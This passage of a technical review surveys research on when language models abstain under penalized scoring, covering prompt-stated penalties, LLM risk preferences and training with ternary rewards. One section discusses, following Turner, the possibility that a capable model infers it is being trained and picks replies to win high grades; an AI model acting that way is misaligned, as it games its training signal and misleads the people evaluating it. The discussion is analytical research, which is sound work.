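They then intervened inside Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in its internal activity between questions on which it had been more confident and questions on which it had been less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it handled new questions. Raising this confidence signal made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers had sorted the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The signal may therefore contain some of the inclination to abstain, in which case part of the effect would result from how the signal was constructed. The researchers also left out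 Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding applies to models that abstain fairly readily.

This need not conflict with the flat abstention rates that Wang and colleagues found. A model can decline the questions it is least sure about and still use the same confidence threshold whatever the penalty. An exam candidate who always skips the twenty questions she is least sure about, without reading the marking rules, is doing much the same.

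Moon also compared the models' decisions with the "True" probabilities, but the results were less conclusive. For each model, Moon asked whether it would have lost fewer correct answers by abstaining on the same number of questions but choosing those with the lowest probabilities. On average it would have, but the difference was small, varied widely between models, and changed with the grading method.

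To test more directly whether models compare their chance of being correct with the threshold, Moon gave them that probability. In each prompt, Moon showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9. The small models averaged 0.037 on a scale where a model following the rule exactly would score 1 and a model ignoring the threshold would score 0.

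That scoring is strict, because a model that became gradually more willing to answer around the correct threshold would get only about 0.22. The switching point, the stated probability at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain, is easier to interpret. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the released OLMo 3 had switching points of 55%, 64% and 68%, a rise of only 13 points while the threshold rose by 40. Tulu 3's switching point fell from 11% to 5%, so it became slightly more willing to answer as the threshold rose.

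OLMo 3's result looks like a failure to apply the threshold, since its decisions depended heavily on the probability it was given. Moon cautions that the test can't rule out other causes. The results for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret because their decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on a shorter version with 20 questions, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 respectively. But on ordinary questions with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the extra line. Being able to apply a threshold to a number in the prompt was evidently not enough to make them apply it to their own answers.

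In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues also varied a stated threshold. They told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. They report that the models used confidence to follow this instruction. According to Moon's summary of the results, abstention rose with the threshold but did not follow it exactly, and GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A test-taker maximizing its score on four-option questions would never abstain at that threshold, because at least one option must have a probability of 25% or more.

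### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined both incentives in one prompt. A correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence report and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With a reward r for abstaining, answering pays when

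$$p-(1-p)\lambda>r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda+r}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here that gives (1 + 0.4)/2, so a model should answer when it is more than 70% sure.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions when given no special instructions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Despite this large improvement, it would have averaged about 0.34 points per question under the prompt's payoffs, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by declining every question.

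GPT-5 mini would have scored higher, about 0.45 points, with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, even though that prompt included no payoffs. The model answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. It also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Zong and colleagues could measure this because they asked for a best guess after every abstention. The same instruction made Llama-3-8B almost useless, because it then answered only two questions in a thousand.

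Zong and colleagues identify the announced reward for abstaining as the strongest influence on whether a model answers selectively. Moon summarizes their experiments as showing that models responded far more to this reward than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference follows from the scoring arithmetic and needn't reflect a human-like framing effect. Starting from the payoffs above, adding 0.1 to the reward raises the answering threshold from 70% to 75%, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to about 71.4%. An ideal score-maximizer would therefore also react more strongly to the reward, by a factor of more than three at this point. To show a bias, a test has to compare changes in the reward and penalty that move the threshold by the same amount.

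A model may respond strongly to the presence of a reward without taking account of its size. In Moon's experiments, the threshold was the reward for abstaining, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the results are consistent with each other if models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns anything.

### Why the studies disagree

Question difficulty explains some of the differences. On GSM8K a strong model is right most of the time, so low penalties give it little reason to abstain. SimpleQA contains many questions that even frontier models get wrong. But Wang and colleagues found hardly any abstention on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still.

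The kind of question and the wording around it probably matter more than the model's generation. GPT-5-mini, which appears in three of these studies, declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no rule in the prompt and only 3% of PopQA questions without special instructions, and it still answered most of Humanity's Last Exam under heavy penalties. Differences between model generations can't explain this spread, because all three results come from the same model.

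The rules also differed in how much the model had to work out. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty and asked for the highest expected score, so the model had to derive the threshold itself. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage. A frontier model can easily calculate that a 9-point penalty means answering only when it is more than 90% confident, but it may not do so before answering a trivia question.

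Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count abstentions. Moon used a language model as the grader, which counted some evasive replies as abstentions even though they didn't open by declining to answer. Under the plain rule, nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were evasive replies like these. A second method, which looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, found almost none. A study that counts only explicit refusals could therefore report almost no abstentions for a model that often gives no definite answer.

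When Moon gave the small models 200 SimpleQA-style questions with the rule Kalai and colleagues had used, none of the four released versions abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The wording was the same and the questions were similar, so the frontier models most likely responded to the threshold when these did not because they are more capable. Long reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, which is well within chance. The frontier models in the *Nature* test date from 2025, and more recent ones may follow a stated threshold better.

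Finally, a model may decide better whether to answer when it doesn't have to work out the answer at the same time. According to Moon, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but still departed from the best strategy. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision alone, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Moon saw a similar improvement after removing the question and answer from the test with supplied probabilities, so that the prompt mentioned only an unspecified quiz question, a probability and the rule. The small models' average score rose from 0.037 to 0.18, and the released Tulu 3's rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

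## Do models have stable risk preferences?

When Moon supplied the probability of being correct, each quiz question became a gamble with known odds. Other researchers have tested whether models have risk preferences by giving them many such gambles, mostly using methods that economists developed for people.

A model with a stable risk preference would make much the same choices when researchers repeated a prompt, reworded it or swapped the order of the options. It would treat two gambles with the same odds and payoffs alike. It would also be about as cautious with money as with crops or medical treatment, though this requirement is debatable because there can be good reasons to take fewer risks with a patient than with a bet. A model that always picked the option with the higher expected value would pass all these tests and would be risk-neutral.

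### Overconfident or bold?

Counting abstentions can't reveal a model's risk preference, because a model that overestimates its accuracy and one that underweights the penalty can give the same answers and get the same score. Suppose a model faces a penalty of λ = 3, so its answering threshold should be 75%, and it answers a group of questions on which it is right only 60% of the time. It may estimate its chance of being right at 80%, in which case answering is the correct decision given a wrong estimate. Or its estimate may be accurate, but it treats the 3-point loss as 1.5 points, which lowers its threshold to 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

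Testing the model at several penalties may not help. In terms of odds, a score-maximizer answers when p/(1−p) > λ. A model that doubles its odds of being right answers when

$$2\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}>\lambda ,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{\lambda}{2},$$

and the second condition describes a model with accurate odds that halves its losses. The two behave identically at every penalty. Other kinds of overconfidence would show up. A model that adds 20 percentage points to its chances would start answering at 70% when λ = 9, while the loss-halving model would start at 82%. But a researcher would have to know what kind of overconfidence to look for. The near-absence of abstention that Wang and colleagues found under heavy penalties therefore fits a bold model as well as an overconfident one.

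Kumaran and colleagues partly separated the two. They used two rounds of questions to work out that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That is the threshold for a penalty of 3.3, although the prompt mentioned no points. But the 77% figure depends on a correction. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the scores behind them by 4.1 to match its accuracy. Without the correction, the switching point is above 99%, which would match a penalty of more than 100. GPT-4o therefore looks moderately or extremely cautious, depending on whether we take the corrected or the raw probability to be its belief.

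### Snap choices between lotteries

Lotteries avoid this problem because the prompt states the odds. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment on people and gave each pair to seven models 256 times. They fitted prospect theory to the choices using three numbers: a, the weight of losses relative to gains; s, how quickly the appeal of larger amounts levels off; and g, how the chooser distorts probabilities.

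The theory fitted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B too poorly for the estimates to mean much. The other five models had similar values of s, between 0.43 and 0.60, compared with 0.67 for people, but their loss weights varied widely, from 0.01 to 4.0.

The fitted formula also implies an answering threshold for a penalized exam. Under it, a model answers when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\left(a\,\lambda^{s}\right)^{1/g},$$

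which reduces to the usual rule when a, s and g all equal 1. The last column below applies this formula to the published values at λ = 3, where a score-maximizer would use 75%.

| | Loss weight a | Implied threshold at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.63 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.00 | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 24% |

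GPT-5-mini has the heaviest loss weight in the table, but its threshold is below 75% because its unusually high g gives very little weight to unlikely outcomes, including unlikely losses. At λ = 100, its implied threshold would still be only 77%, when it should be 99%. This extrapolates far beyond the 35 lottery pairs used to fit the formula, but it illustrates how a model could be strongly loss-averse and still barely react to a stated penalty.

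The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases, such as "highly likely", that each model had treated as equivalent in a separate test. The values of s changed little for most models, but the loss weights and the distortion of probabilities changed more, so a model could appear to weigh losses differently when probabilities were given in words.

All this concerns quick choices, because Wang, Lin and colleagues turned reasoning off or forbade the models to calculate expected values. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also asked for immediate choices, and found more order. They made 12 models pick between investment portfolios by producing a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the researchers assumed that a model values it at

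$$\mu-\beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the difference amounts to, take a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The models should prefer the first if their β is above 0.0056. By the published estimates, four of the 12 would do so and eight would take the riskier one.

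The models never preferred a portfolio that was worse on both counts, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is reasonably good evidence that they have a preference, at least within one kind of choice. But irrelevant features also affected their choices. When offered two identical portfolios, several models strongly favored one position on the list, and adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster point out that this instability matters only when the options are nearly equal in value. On an exam this is a minor fault, because a wrong decision near the threshold loses few points on average.

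Wording can cause bigger problems when a model has to apply a threshold to its own answers. With the threshold prompt that Kumaran and colleagues had used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, where no answer can qualify, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of the 20. The researchers used the paraphrase that made it abstain every time.

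### Newer models do the arithmetic

Models have made their steadiest choices so far in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). They chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and faced each sure amount 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the amount at which it switches from gambling to taking the sure amount. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and may choose either option at 10. If it takes the sure 10, its certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

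Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed more erratically among the small versions, where one model's choices went from cautious, at 7.23, to a certainty equivalent of 10.02 in a single update.

The researchers also gave four frontier models 37 rewordings of the gamble and 31 versions with an extra detail, such as that a financial advisor would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5 did. Swapping the order of the options shifted its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time shifted it by 1.46. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but this is a slip, since higher numbers in its results mean less stability.)

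Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models have become steadier in their choices because they calculate expected value, which gives the same result however the question is framed. Older models also came closer to risk-neutral when they explained their reasoning or saw all the options at once, both of which make the calculation easier. If this is right, the models are following a procedure and may have no deeper attitude to risk. That would suit penalized scoring, because the answering threshold assumes a test-taker who calculates expected value.

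It would also help to explain why Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion everywhere, since a model that must reply with one letter has no room to calculate. Their choice of subject may also have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to neutral in most of the realistic scenarios that Mikaelson and colleagues wrote, but became strongly risk-averse when the scenario was a pension fund. The two studies agree on Qwen3 8B, which was the least risk-averse model in Buchanan and Foster's study and the only one without risk aversion in Mikaelson and colleagues'.

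The models also became more risk-averse as the sums grew. In gambles with two equally likely outcomes, 50% below and 50% above the average, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value for certainty when the average was $10 and 24% when it was $10 million. In the larger gamble, it would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8%. People show a similar pattern when real money is at stake, and the models may have learned it from human writing.

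Some models also changed their choices depending on who would receive the tokens.

| Certainty equivalent, in tokens | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

A model that is more careful with a user's money than with its own play money is only technically inconsistent. Many people would want an assistant to behave this way.

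Opus 5 was furthest from risk-neutral in the realistic scenarios, where it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13. In one of them, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14. It explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. Such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice. If this one does, Opus 5 wasn't avoiding risk, because it didn't want more decisions without review. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values the prize.

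### Do points matter to a model?

The same difficulty arises with exam points. A candidate wants points because they lead to a grade, but points in a prompt bring a model no benefit. Mikaelson and colleagues tested a similar case by attaching consequences to tokens. In some prompts, more tokens meant more computer processors for the model or for another AI. In others, they meant stronger steering towards helpful behavior, or $10 per token for a person.

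Of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol reacted, nearly always by becoming more cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not react to the processors or the steering, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when a person stood to receive money.

We can't conclude from this that GPT-5.6 Sol is indifferent to the consequences. If every extra token is worth as much as the last, a risk-neutral chooser switches at the same point whether a token is worth a cent or a thousand dollars. The experiment can detect a change in caution but not whether the model cares about winning. A shift towards caution doesn't prove that a model cares either, because it could be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, who become careful when the stakes sound real. The researchers also did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the payoffs.

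The experiment does show that most of these models chose whichever option was worth more tokens, or came close to it, even when tokens were worth nothing. So a payoff can guide a model's choices simply as part of the task description, without mattering to the model. This makes it less likely that models ignore error penalties in a quiz because points mean nothing to them. More likely, they ignore the penalties because a quiz question doesn't state the odds, as a lottery does.

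### Setting the attitude

If a model's risk preference doesn't suit the task, a developer can try to change it with instructions. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) used prompts based on 400 invented people, half men and half women, with two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Giving Llama and OLMo a persona changed how they described that person's attitude to risk and how they invested $10, but barely affected their choices between gambles and sure amounts. Llama described 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse when asked directly. When it played each person with $10 to invest, it put an average of $5.11 into stocks for the women and $6.33 for the men. The difference nearly disappeared when it chose between gambles and sure amounts in the same roles, with a fitted loss weight of 0.49 for the women and 0.52 for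 the men.

Training had more effect. Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of statements and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For a persona labeled risk-seeking, the preferred statement might be that risky bets feel thrilling. The training pairs contained no lotteries, but the models' lottery choices still changed. Llama's loss weight fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for new personas who sought risk in every respect, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for thoroughly cautious ones. Before training, Llama had wrongly given losses more weight when playing the risk-seekers than when playing the cautious personas. After training, it still played the cautious personas as if a loss mattered only about half as much as a gain. The changes in OLMo were much smaller.

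Buchanan and Foster trained on the choices themselves and got closer to their targets. They calculated how strongly a chooser with a given β should prefer one portfolio to another, then adjusted Llama 3.1 8B until its preferences matched. The model started at a β of about 0.009. With a target of 0.0001 it ended at 0.000087 on portfolios it hadn't seen in training, and with a target of 0.0045 it ended at 0.00456. It also became much less sensitive to the position of the options. Buchanan and Foster tested it only on portfolios like those used in training, so we don't know whether it would also become bolder about answering quiz questions.

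### Measuring a population and measuring a version

An exam board can take candidates' risk attitudes into account when it sets a penalty. Burgos calculated a penalty rule for a typical candidate, and although it doesn't suit everyone, next year's candidates will probably resemble this year's. A benchmark designer has no comparable population to measure. The models on a leaderboard come from a few developers, their risk attitudes can differ, and an update can change a model's attitude without notice. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, Opus 5.5 is more risk-averse than Opus 5 and often refuses to choose. A penalty set for one would be wrong for the other, and perhaps also for the first if the prompt were worded differently.

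People are inconsistent too. In the study by Frey and colleagues, people's risk-taking in one gambling task did little to predict their risk-taking in another. By that standard, a model that gives the same certainty equivalent under dozens of rewordings is more consistent than a person. Its preferences are also easier to measure, because researchers can present the same gamble 256 times in separate conversations without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the responses.

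An exam board can tolerate inconsistent candidates as long as the average over thousands of them is stable, and individual quirks partly cancel in that average. A model's quirks don't cancel in this way, because the same model makes the decision in every conversation. If a sentence in the prompt makes the model less likely to risk an answer, it does so for everyone whose prompt contains that sentence. A test designer who wants to allow for a model's risk attitude therefore has to measure it again for each version of the model, using the wording of the actual test.

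Models that reliably calculate expected values may have little risk preference to correct for. They treat stated gambles almost as the threshold formula assumes, at least at low stakes, and any points they lose on a penalized quiz are more likely to come from estimating p poorly or from not applying the formula to it.

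## What does a penalty do when it is a training reward?

A penalty stated in a prompt affects a model's replies only if the model takes it into account. Training with the ternary reward uses the same scores of 1, 0 and −λ to update the model's parameters, whether or not the prompt mentions them.

### One training step

For each question, the training program samples several replies, often eight, and scores them. It then calculates each reply's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the other replies to that question. This is usually the reply's reward minus the group's average. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Many developers also add a KL anchor, a term that penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version.

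Suppose two of the eight replies are correct, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". At λ = 3 the rewards add up to 2 − 9 = −7, an average of −0.875.

| | Replies | Reward, right-or-wrong | Advantage | Reward, ternary (λ = 3) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.875 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −3 | −2.125 |
| Abstains | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.875 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and wrong answers have the same negative advantage, so this step makes both less likely. Under the ternary reward, an abstention earns zero but has a positive advantage because the average reward is below zero. Correct answers have a larger advantage, but the model can't try for them without risking wrong ones. The five answers have a total advantage of 2 × 1.875 − 3 × 2.125 = −2.625, against +2.625 for the three abstentions, so on balance the model becomes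 less likely to answer this question.

More generally, if a share c of the replies is correct and a share w is wrong, the average reward is c − λw and an abstention has an advantage of λw − c. This is positive when

$$\frac{c}{c+w}<\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. In the example, 40% of the answers were right and the threshold is 75%, so the step favors abstaining. A candidate has to estimate her chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. In training, the program's count of right and wrong answers replaces this comparison, and the model doesn't have to estimate anything.

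The number of correct answers in a group is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it answers a certain question, so at λ = 3 answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In a group of seven answers and one abstention, five or fewer of the answers will be right about 42% of the time, and the update will favor the abstention. The updates favor the better choice only on average, over many groups.

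If the model answers in all eight replies, training has no abstention to reinforce, and the penalty only multiplies every advantage by 1 + λ compared with right-or-wrong grading. A human test-taker who has never left a question blank can start doing so as soon as she reads the exam rules, but a model must already abstain sometimes before training can make it abstain more. This is one reason developers permit "I don't know" in the training prompt.

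The same parameters produce these eight replies and the model's replies to every other question. An update that makes "I don't know" more probable for one obscure birthday will tend to do the same for other birthdays, and possibly for questions the model could have answered. This is why training on a few thousand questions can teach a model to abstain on new ones.

### A decision or a habit?

A model trained with the ternary reward may abstain as often as a human candidate without representing the penalty at all, whereas a candidate who leaves a blank has usually weighed it. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward in this kind of training is a number that sets the direction and size of a parameter update, though people often describe it as what a trained system wants. Reward strengthens whatever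 computation led to the rewarded output, and that computation need not refer to reward.

A model might decline to give an obscure person's birthday because it has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions that look like this one. It might instead have an internal estimate of its chance of being right and abstain when that is low. Or it might have inferred that its replies are being graded and choose them to get a high grade. If all three lead to the same replies, they earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor one over the others.

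A training penalty can change how often a model abstains even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In the Reinforced Hesitation experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues used the ternary reward to train six copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty. The prompt told every copy to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident and didn't mention points, yet the copies ended up abstaining at very different rates. The researchers sorted 44 of the abstentions by the reasons in the model's written reasoning. Effort, such as the problem taking too long, was the reason in 59% of them, and most of the rest were about difficulty or a contradiction. The talk of time may partly echo a length limit in the prompt, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced a reply.

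One objection to Turner's view is that it matters little for predicting behavior. Training keeps strengthening the better-scored replies, so a policy trained for long enough will act like a score-maximizer on familiar questions, whatever happens inside it. The threshold derivation above supports this, since the updates push the policy towards the rule an ideal candidate would follow. The distinction matters more on unfamiliar prompts. If someone added an irrelevant sentence to a question, a model that wanted points would still abstain, but a model that had only learned a habit of abstaining might not.

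Turner's argument also doesn't rule out a model that pursues reward. A capable model trained on text about reinforcement learning could infer that it is being trained and choose answers that the grader will score highly. The argument is weakest for systems that predict the reward of each possible action and pick the highest, because they are designed to seek reward. Ordinary language-model training has no such component, but a model could learn something similar if the reward depended on a number in the prompt. Several of the experiments below test whether this happens.

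### Training with one fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the ternary reward with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG when the prompt included documents from a search. The penalized scores in the last two columns can be calculated from the other figures.

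| | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 0.05 | −0.82 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 0.37 | −0.02 |

Right-or-wrong training produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Training with the ternary reward produced 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers, but half as many wrong ones. Some of its improvement over the untrained model therefore comes from better answers, and the rest from abstaining. Without the search documents, the trained Llama was right slightly less often than before training (38.7% against 40.1%), but its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%.

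The abstentions were well placed, at least on the hardest questions. On a subset that almost no method got right, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly every question wrong. The change also carried over to three question sets not used in training. Averaged over all four sets, the share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% when the models had search documents.

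At λ = 1, a group of replies encourages abstention when its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones, because its average reward is then negative. Wei and colleagues' explanation of the effect is too simple, because it treats every group with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention and only groups of wrong answers and abstentions as encouraging it. A group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions still encourages abstention.

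The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping a wrong answer at −1. With a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is above 25%, 50% or 75%. Abstention rose with this threshold, as it should, from 15.4% of questions to 24.0% and 33.7%. The researchers preferred the middle setting because it had the highest truthfulness score, but that score is the same as penalized scoring at λ = 1, which the middle setting used as its training reward. At λ = 3, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining would have scored higher, at about +0.03 points per question against −0.02 for the middle setting.

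Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty over a wider range. In their logic puzzles, the model has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Trained with λ = 0, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and got nearly all the others wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. With λ = 10, it abstained on about a third and answered more than 99% of the rest correctly. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

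With λ = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of even the easier puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300, that had dropped to 10%, while it still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. A candidate wouldn't change her approach this way in response to a printed rule. A trained model's behavior therefore depends on when the developer stops training, as well as on the penalty.

Only some of the final abstentions look excessive. On two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved 86% and 88% of the time, the λ = 10 model always abstained. At λ = 10, abstaining is correct when the chance of success is below 91%, so these abstentions were correct if the two models were equally able. But the λ = 10 model also abstained 72% of the time on a puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved on every attempt. In one reply to that puzzle, it made good progress before giving up because of the time and complexity.

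The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Penalty in training | Answering threshold | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
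| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 cut wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9. A little of the drop in wrong answers came from tidier formatting, because badly formatted replies counted as wrong and made up 1.6 percentage points at λ = 0. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 cut wrong answers by 2.5 percentage points and correct answers by 19. That is nearly eight correct answers lost for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error really deserves a penalty of more than eight points. Scored at λ = 10, the last model in the table would get about 0.35 per question, and the first would get −0.26.

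These figures probably make the training look slightly more effective than it was, because for each penalty the researchers chose the best-scoring version from the training run using the same 2,538 problems on which they report the results. The overall pattern is too large for this to explain. It contrasts sharply with their own tests of finished models, which hardly abstained more when the penalty stated in the prompt rose from 1 to 100.

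### Can one model learn to follow any stated penalty?

Each of these models has learned one level of caution, so a hospital that wanted λ = 10 and a trivia app that wanted λ = 0 would need different models. A human test-taker can adjust to either penalty after reading a line of instructions. A developer could try to teach a model this flexibility by varying the penalty during training, stating it in each prompt and using it to compute the reward.

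Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each question. The resulting model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained throughout on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better.

They suggest this happens because training can quickly find a policy that ignores the penalty stated in the prompt and still earns most of the available reward. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward over many questions is the same as if every question had a penalty of 3.6. Its best policy is then to answer whenever its confidence is above 3.6/4.6, or 78%. Adjusting to the stated penalty brings a smaller additional gain and is harder to learn.

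Instead of using rewards, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate target replies. Moon estimated how likely the model was to be right on each of 2,276 trivia questions, and wrote a target reply that gave the answer if the estimate was above the threshold stated in the prompt and abstained if it was below. The training prompts used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. After training, the model answered 31% of new questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. But at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 0.5. The model had learned how to respond to two particular prompts, but not to treat the threshold as a quantity.

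Training on four thresholds helped. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it gained points at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't trained on. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, because its decisions at a new threshold never matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighboring one it had trained on.

The two-threshold model's behavior also supports the idea of a learned habit. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the question, the share of questions the model answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to over 90%. The model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on how often other models got them right, so it seems to have learned which questions are hard in general more than which ones it could answer itself. Qwen2.5 7B gained points at the new threshold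 of 0.75 after the same training, so the failure isn't universal, but Moon ran this experiment only once, on 500 questions.

Two papers from October 2026 tested reinforcement learning again and reached different conclusions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%. At a threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This is the ternary reward multiplied by 1 − t, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct exceeds t.

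Training made the model far more cautious. Averaged over the two test thresholds, it answered 27.6% of the questions, compared with 79.4% for the untrained model given the same kind of prompt, and the error rate on answered questions fell from 43% to 22%. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share it answered by only 2.0 points. The share fell by 2.2 points in control runs where the prompts varied in the same way but the reward always used 75%, so the small response didn't depend on the reward matching the stated threshold. Models trained with the matching reward scored higher on average, but the difference varied so much between runs that it may be due to chance. A separate component that decided which of the original model's answers to release gave clearer gains.

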